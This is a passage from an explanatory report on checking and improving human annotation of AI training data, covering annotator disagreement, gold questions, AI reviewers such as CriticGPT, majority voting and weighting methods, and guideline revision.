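Keeping every vote also keeps the careless ones. The workers who labelled Reddit posts without reading them often disagreed, but a model would have learned nothing useful from their disagreement. Plank calls separating errors from genuine variation an open problem.

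*RE-PO* (2025) offers evidence for giving some annotators less weight. Its method estimates how reliable each annotator is and reduces the influence of unreliable ones on training. Applied to the 227 annotators in MultiPref, it rated most as reliable and a smaller group as less so, and the resulting chatbots scored better on a standard test than those trained without it. But the method can't show why someone's choices look unreliable, so the smaller group may include careful people with unusual tastes.

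Asking people the same question again gives more information. In each of these three imaginary projects, 60% of the votes are for A:

| What produces the 60–40 split | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|
| 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B | 100% |
| Everyone leans slightly towards A and chooses it 60% of the time | 52% |
| 20% of people read the answers and always choose A; the rest guess | 60% |

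Repeated labels can therefore show whether annotators hold firm, opposing views. They are worse at separating weak preferences from guesses, because both produce unstable answers. With enough repeats, a few people in the third project would always be consistent and many would be at chance, while everyone in the second would be about equally inconsistent. But a careless worker who always clicks A would also look perfectly consistent. Repeated labels also failed to separate ambiguous texts from subjective ones in the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues described earlier.

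Annotators' reasons are harder to fake than their labels and easier to judge. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to explain every label they gave when deciding whether one sentence followed from another. In a second round, annotators judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. The researchers count a label as an error if the reason for it is invalid, and they count disagreement as legitimate variation if more than one label for the same item has a valid reason.

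Suppose the first sentence is "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" and the second is "He is performing for an audience." One annotator thinks the second sentence follows, because people on stages usually have audiences. Another thinks it might be false, because he could be rehearsing. Both reasons are sensible, so both labels can stay. A third annotator misreads "on" as "off" and labels the pair a contradiction, which she would probably correct in the second round.

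This takes a lot of work. The study collected 1,933 explanations and 7,732 judgements for 500 items, or about 15 judgements per item. A commercial project could do it for a sample of disputed items and use the results to decide how to treat the rest. Automatic methods might reduce the work, but the best one in the 2024 study, GPT-4, was worse than people at finding the errors.

A discussion can help separate errors from real disagreement if everyone submits a label first. An annotator who changes her answer because she had missed the word "not" has corrected an error. If she changes it only because a senior colleague disagrees, the final labels hide a real disagreement. The team should keep the original labels and record why people changed them. If the discussion reveals a gap in the instructions, a project that labels according to a policy needs a new rule.

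Projects that collect opinions can still check whether people are paying attention. Röttger and colleagues cite research across eight countries in which people differed widely about how harmful sexually explicit language was, but agreed that support for mass murder was very harmful. A client could use items like those supporting mass murder as gold questions and leave items like those with explicit language unscored. Someone who repeatedly marks calls for mass murder as harmless has probably not read them, but a tolerant rating of explicit language may be a sincere opinion.

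## How is the work checked, and which checks improve the data?

In annotation projects, software usually tests the labels, reviewers correct them, and the client decides whether to accept them. These checks are fairly good at catching careless work but much worse at catching mistakes that come from the instructions, because the annotators, the reviewers and the people who write the gold labels often rely on the same instructions.

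### From automatic tests to the client

*Hands-On Tutorial* (Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2024) outlines the checks in a commercial project but gives no results. Most of its authors work for Toloka, a company that sells annotation. Annotators first take an exam. While they work, they answer hidden gold questions, and software checks features such as spelling and length and looks for signs of fraud. Several people may label the same item. Experts then audit some of the work, and software, language models or experts may run more tests on the finished dataset before the client accepts it.

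| Check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Entry exam | People who can't do the task or haven't read the instructions | Tiredness and changing habits later on |
| Automatic tests | Missing fields, wrong formats, impossibly fast answers | A wrong answer in the right format |
| Hidden gold questions | Careless work on the kinds of item they cover | Wrong gold labels and problems with other kinds of item |
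| Several labels per item | One person's slips | Mistakes that most people make |
| Reviewer | Errors the reviewer recognises | Errors the reviewer would also make |
| Client's sample | Common problems, and labels that don't suit the client's purpose | Rare errors |

The client knows best what the data are for, but may miss rare errors when checking only a sample. If one label in 1,000 is dangerously wrong and the client inspects 200 at random, the chance of seeing even one such label is only 18%. A dataset of 50,000 labels would contain about 50 of them.

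Many teams also look through some labels informally. Eight of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed did this to see whether the labels passed the "sniff test". A quick look can expose a misunderstanding that agreement scores would hide, but teams rarely write down what they find.

Even well-qualified reviewers disagree about what is correct. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked two datasets that translate English sentences into logical formulas. Two reviewers with training in logic examined each item. Before discussing their verdicts, they disagreed on 9.1% of cases in one dataset and 7% in the other about whether the original formula was correct. A firm with only one reviewer per item would not have noticed these disagreements.

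### How thoroughly do researchers check their data?

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) covers 591 papers that introduced text datasets. It grades only the roughly 300 that used human annotators. Around 30% of these were rated subpar for quality management, 45% sufficient and 25% excellent. A subpar paper reported no inspection, agreement score or other check, although it might have combined several people's labels.

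One author did all the grading, and some researchers may have run checks they didn't report. But the papers came from leading conferences and mostly described popular datasets, so Klie and colleagues think their results make the field look better than it is. They did not study commercial annotation firms.

About half of the papers (52%) reported agreement, but only 18% estimated how many of the final labels were wrong. Just 18% mentioned training annotators, and 10% mentioned revising the labelling scheme or guidelines.

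The error estimates were often imprecise because the samples were small, with a median of 200 items. If a reviewer finds 10 errors in 200 labels, the estimated error rate is 5%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2.4% to 9%. With 25 errors in 500 labels, the range is 3.3% to 7.3%. Klie and colleagues recommend inspecting at least 500.

A larger sample won't help if the inspectors overlook errors. The creators of TACRED, a dataset about relations between people, organisations and other things, inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later inspected the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. At that rate, a random sample of 300 should have contained about 72 errors, but the creators found about 20. Chance can't explain such a large gap, so the creators probably accepted many labels that the later researchers rejected. Klie and colleagues nevertheless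 cite this case as a reason to inspect more items.

### Why checking turns into scoring people

An annotation firm whose contract promises 97% accuracy has to keep its measured accuracy at or above that figure. If accuracy falls, a manager can quickly list the annotators with the lowest scores and retrain or remove them. Checking whether the instructions caused the errors takes longer, because somebody has to read the disputed items and perhaps tell a paying client that its guidelines are unclear.

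The same records can point to either problem. Suppose 20 annotators label the same 100 road images, and a reviewer marks 100 of their 2,000 labels wrong. Their average accuracy is 95%, and most of them miss a 97% target. If 60 of the errors are on four images in which dry grass looks like gravel, the annotators' average accuracy on the other 96 images is 97.9%. A manager who sorts the errors by annotator will see a weak workforce, and will have to sort them by image to see that the guidelines need a rule about grass.

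Sorting by item can also expose a bad gold label. If annotators are right 95% of the time but half of them fail a particular gold question, bad luck is very unlikely to be the reason. The gold label may be wrong, or the question may be ambiguous or unusually hard.

The Indian and Chinese firms described earlier tended to blame individuals. Among the research projects that Klie and colleagues studied, nearly as many reported revising guidelines (10%) as removing annotators (13%). Researchers usually write their own guidelines, so they don't have to persuade a client to change them.

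### AI reviewers

Scale AI uses AI agents to check the annotations it sells. The company post *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (Scale, 2026) describes the system, called Archie. The agents compare each annotation with the project's quality rules, and human experts handle unusual cases. An automated process adjusts the agents' instructions until their judgements match a set of ideal examples. The company says it requires Archie to match expert reviewers before using it.

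Archie also checks annotators' work for signs that a chatbot wrote an answer and for behaviour that suggests little effort. A separate model selects which projects to offer people based on their skills, background and past work.

Scale, which sells the data, says the AI laboratories it works with accept 97% of it on the first pass. That doesn't mean 97% of the labels are right, because a laboratory may accept data with errors it hasn't noticed. The post also doesn't report how often Archie rejects good work.

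False alarms matter more when annotators are accurate. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80% of wrong labels and wrongly flags 3% of correct ones. If 30 labels in 1,000 are wrong, it flags 24 of them along with 29 correct labels, so most of its flags are mistaken. If 425 labels in 1,000 are wrong, it flags 340 of them along with 17 correct ones, and about 95% of its flags are right. A firm that counted every flag as an error would give a flawless annotator an expected score of 97%, so she could easily miss a 98% target.

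However, AI reviewers can find errors that people miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise ChatGPT's answers. CriticGPT caught more deliberately inserted programming errors than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

They also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person read the criticism, reviewed the answer, and found a serious fault in 24% of cases. When second annotators reviewed "flawless" answers without any criticism, they found comparable faults in only 6%. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favour, because it had already picked out suspicious answers and the reviewers had read its criticism. Reviewers also found no serious fault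 in about three-quarters of the answers it flagged.

CriticGPT working alone invented errors and raised trivial objections most often, people working with it did so less often, and people working without it did so least. McAleese and colleagues also warn that AI critics may introduce consistent biases into the labels. Current models are much more capable than CriticGPT, so these false-alarm rates are out of date, but a developer still needs to measure false alarms as well as errors caught.

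An AI reviewer can also approve obvious mistakes. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in a table of information from published studies, which was not AI training data. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four irrelevant passages. It missed all 40 entries placed in the wrong row or column, and cited page numbers to support them. A person who saw those page numbers might have assumed that the model had checked the original studies.

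### When people see the model's answer first

Many projects ask people to approve or correct labels from a model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how this affects people's answers in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and chose from 20 labels. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Only some workers saw suggestions from GPT-4.

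Without suggestions, the crowd chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, it chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how they appeared on screen. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the effect. People also took longer with suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, though part of the extra time may have gone on a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

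The change also made GPT-4 look better. Its average F1 score was 0.47 when measured against the unassisted workers' labels and 0.79 when measured against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although the model had not changed. The change could also have altered the conclusions of a study of vaccination. Unassisted workers found four excerpts in which people said they based their decisions on data, whereas workers with suggestions found 19.

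The experiment doesn't show which labels were better, because there was no independent answer key. Unassisted people may have overlooked labels that applied. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of texts that reveal something about the speaker, gives some evidence of this. When an expert rechecked texts on which annotators and a model had disagreed, at least 90% of the annotators' labels were right in eight of nine categories, but the annotators had often missed about half of the labels that applied. The model caught some of the missing labels, such as one for an Italian comment suggesting that the speaker was vegetarian. The texts were chosen because of disagreements, so annotators probably missed a smaller share of labels in the data as a whole.

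Suggestions may have less influence on trained annotators or on other tasks. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hateful posts that combine text and images, found that annotators agreed with each other about as much with model hints (a kappa of 0.59) as without them (0.57). If the hints had strongly pulled everyone towards the same answer, agreement should have risen more. But the study did not measure whether annotators moved towards the model's labels, and the two figures come from different posts.

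The simplest safeguard is to collect a person's answer before showing them the model's, as *WhoSaidIt* did. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) proposes showing reviewers two conflicting model outputs, so that they have no single suggestion to approve. With both methods, people can still use the model's output to catch something they missed.

Another option is to show checkers evidence instead of a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested ten kinds of AI assistance for people checking facts in answers from Google's Gemini. The people checked sentences about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. They relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence. Search results and quotations alone helped them when the AI was right and did not mislead them when it was wrong. As people gained practice, though, this evidence stopped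 making a difference, and showing them the AI's verdicts became harmful.

### What extra votes can correct

Majority voting tolerates individual mistakes, so it can produce accurate labels without near-perfect annotators. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

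0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.939

Now suppose the instructions mislead everyone on a tenth of the items, and the annotators are right 85% of the time on the rest.

| Labels per item | Accuracy with clear instructions | Accuracy if everyone is misled on 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 76.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 84.5% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 87.6% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 88.9% |

With the misleading instructions, adding more votes cannot raise accuracy above 90%. Three labels per item with clear instructions give better data than seven without them, for less than half the labelling cost.

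Voting can also cost less than the table suggests. A project can collect two labels first and ask a third person only when the two differ. On a yes-or-no question, a third vote can't change the result if the first two agree, so accuracy is the same as with three labels. If each person is 85% accurate, two people will differ on 25.5% of items, so the project needs about 2.26 labels per item instead of three.

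Real annotators tend to make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Jain and colleagues, individuals without AI help were right 75.1% of the time on 1,918 sentences. If their errors had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The majority was right only 80.6% of the time, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Some sentences were probably difficult for almost everyone, and the researchers treated ties as "inaccurate", which may also have affected the result.

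People completed about 25 ratings an hour, so 5.5 ratings took roughly 13 minutes, compared with 2.4 minutes for one. The project used more than five times the labour to raise accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

### Giving reliable annotators more weight

A simple majority vote can also be less accurate than the best annotator. Suppose one person is right 95% of the time and two others are right 70% of the time, again with independent errors. Their majority is right 88.9% of the time, so the project would do better to use the best annotator's labels alone.

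Dawid and Skene published a way to weight the votes in 1979. If annotators are equally accurate on "yes" and "no" items and both answers are equally common, the best weight for someone who is right with probability *p* is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

This gives the best annotator a weight of 2.94 and the other two 0.85 each, so she outvotes them when they both disagree with her. The combined accuracy rises to 95%.

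Klie and colleagues explain that the full method estimates a separate error pattern for each annotator and label. If an annotator never calls a harmless comment hateful but misses half of the hateful ones, the method gives great weight to her "hateful" labels and much less to her "harmless" ones. It doesn't need gold labels, because it can start with the majority labels, use them to estimate each person's error pattern, use those patterns to revise the labels, and repeat until the results stop changing much.

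The method costs little to run once a project has several labels per item, but it can't correct a mistake that most annotators share. If most people misread an instruction, it will rate them as reliable and give less weight to those who read it correctly.

Klie and colleagues report that other research has found weighting can produce better labels than voting, although majority voting is often hard to beat. Only two of the papers they studied used Dawid and Skene's method. In another, majority voting gave better results than a weighted method.

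### Software that finds likely errors

A project can use software to choose which labels to recheck instead of collecting more labels for every item. A common method is to train a model on most of the data, use it to predict the remaining labels, and flag the labels that differ from its confident predictions. In the ten test sets that Northcutt and colleagues examined, workers confirmed that about half of the flagged labels were wrong. If 3% of a dataset's labels are wrong, a reviewer with flags that accurate would check about two items for each error she finds, compared with about 33 without flags.

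This kind of software is poor at finding systematic errors. If annotators always label sarcastic reviews as positive, the model will learn to do the same and won't flag those labels.

Brunello and colleagues used a language model to judge each logical formula directly. In one dataset, 42.5% of the original formulas were wrong, and the model flagged only about 3% of the correct ones as wrong. With the model's help, people had to review less than 20% of the items to bring the dataset to 90% accuracy, compared with more than 76% without it. Checking a fifth of the items can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points, from 57.5% to 77.5%, so the rest of the improvement must have come from the model's own corrections. This method therefore needs a model that can write correct formulas as well as spot bad ones.

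Jain and colleagues used the AI system's confidence to choose which sentences people should judge. The system was right on 87.7% of all sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 it was least sure about. The human majority was right on 71.3% of those 280. Letting people decide only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving them search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. This was more accurate than using human votes for everything, and cheaper because people had to rate only about 15% of the sentences.

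*Double Triangle Annotation* cites research from 2021 in which costs fell by 50% to 96% when people relabelled only the items a model was least confident about.

A reviewer who sees only a model's low-confidence items will miss the errors it makes with high confidence, and these can be common. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared hate speech classifiers trained on human labels with classifiers trained on labels from language models. Classifiers trained on human labels had a confidence above 90% in 2% to 14% of their errors. The share was 11% to 30% for classifiers trained on one language model's labels and 21% to 39% for those trained on another's.

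The model labels cost $29 for 25,000, compared with $316 for the full set of human labels. They also produced better classifiers in three of four comparisons. A project could spend some of the savings on checking a random sample of confident answers, to see how many errors it misses by checking only low-confidence ones.

### An "unsure" option

Annotators can often identify difficult items themselves. Suppose an annotator gets 99% of clear items right but only 60% of difficult ones, and a tenth of the items are difficult. Her overall accuracy is 95.1%. If she marks the difficult ones "unsure" and a specialist labels them with 90% accuracy, the combined accuracy rises to 98.1%. The specialist labels only 10 items in every 100, whereas an audit of 10 random items would include, on average, just one difficult item.

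As with flagged items, an "unsure" option works only if choosing it doesn't count against accuracy. Jain and colleagues let people answer "Can't confidently assess" but asked them to avoid it, and scored it as wrong. That makes sense when measuring how many questions people can answer, but in a paid project it would reward guessing. A project can include some very easy items to catch anyone who uses the option to avoid work.

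An "unsure" option can also help AI reviewers. Brunello and colleagues let their model answer "yes", "no" or "?", so that it did not have to reject a formula just because the English sentence had another reasonable meaning. The closest trial with people tested Shah and Zhou's payment scheme, described earlier, which did not penalize skipping. Errors fell, but the scheme combined skipping with an unusual bonus, so the trial doesn't show how well an "unsure" button would work alone.

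### Revising the guidelines

If annotators disagree because a rule is unclear, revising it can prevent the same mistake on every later item. Klie and colleagues recommend working in batches. A small group labels some items, then the team examines the disagreements and changes the guidelines before labeling more. A team that changes a rule after 500 items can easily recheck all of them, but after 50,000 it may have to relabel a large part of the dataset or accept that early and late labels follow different rules.

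Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, tested a systematic way to find and fix problems in annotation guidelines, using two published sets. They looked for categories that annotators often confused and read the documents involved to decide whether the annotator, the guidelines or the reference label was at fault. They rewrote the vague and conflicting rules they found and tested the new versions on documents they had not used for the revision. The targeted errors became less common.

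The annotators in this test were two language models. People could benefit less from a rewrite, because they might already have asked a colleague what a vague rule meant. Even the two models responded differently to some revisions, though others helped both. The best evidence from people is still the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement.

### Appeals

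Appeals can also correct a reviewer's mistakes. In the earlier example, an annotator and a checker are each right 95% of the time and disagree on 9.5% of items. If the checker's verdict is always final, the finished labels are 95% accurate. If an equally accurate third person settles every disagreement, accuracy rises to 99.3%. This requires less than one extra judgement for every ten labels.

A third opinion on a photograph may take seconds, but one on a computer program could take as long as the 50-minute reviews in OpenAI's study. A project could save time by grouping appeals about the same rule and applying one decision to all of them.

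This calculation assumes that people appeal whenever they disagree, so controlled trials of appeals would be valuable. If annotators appeal only a random half of the verdicts they disagree with, accuracy reaches 97.1% instead of 99.3%. Accuracy will rise even less if they believe, as Juan did in Venezuela, that asking questions could get them banned.
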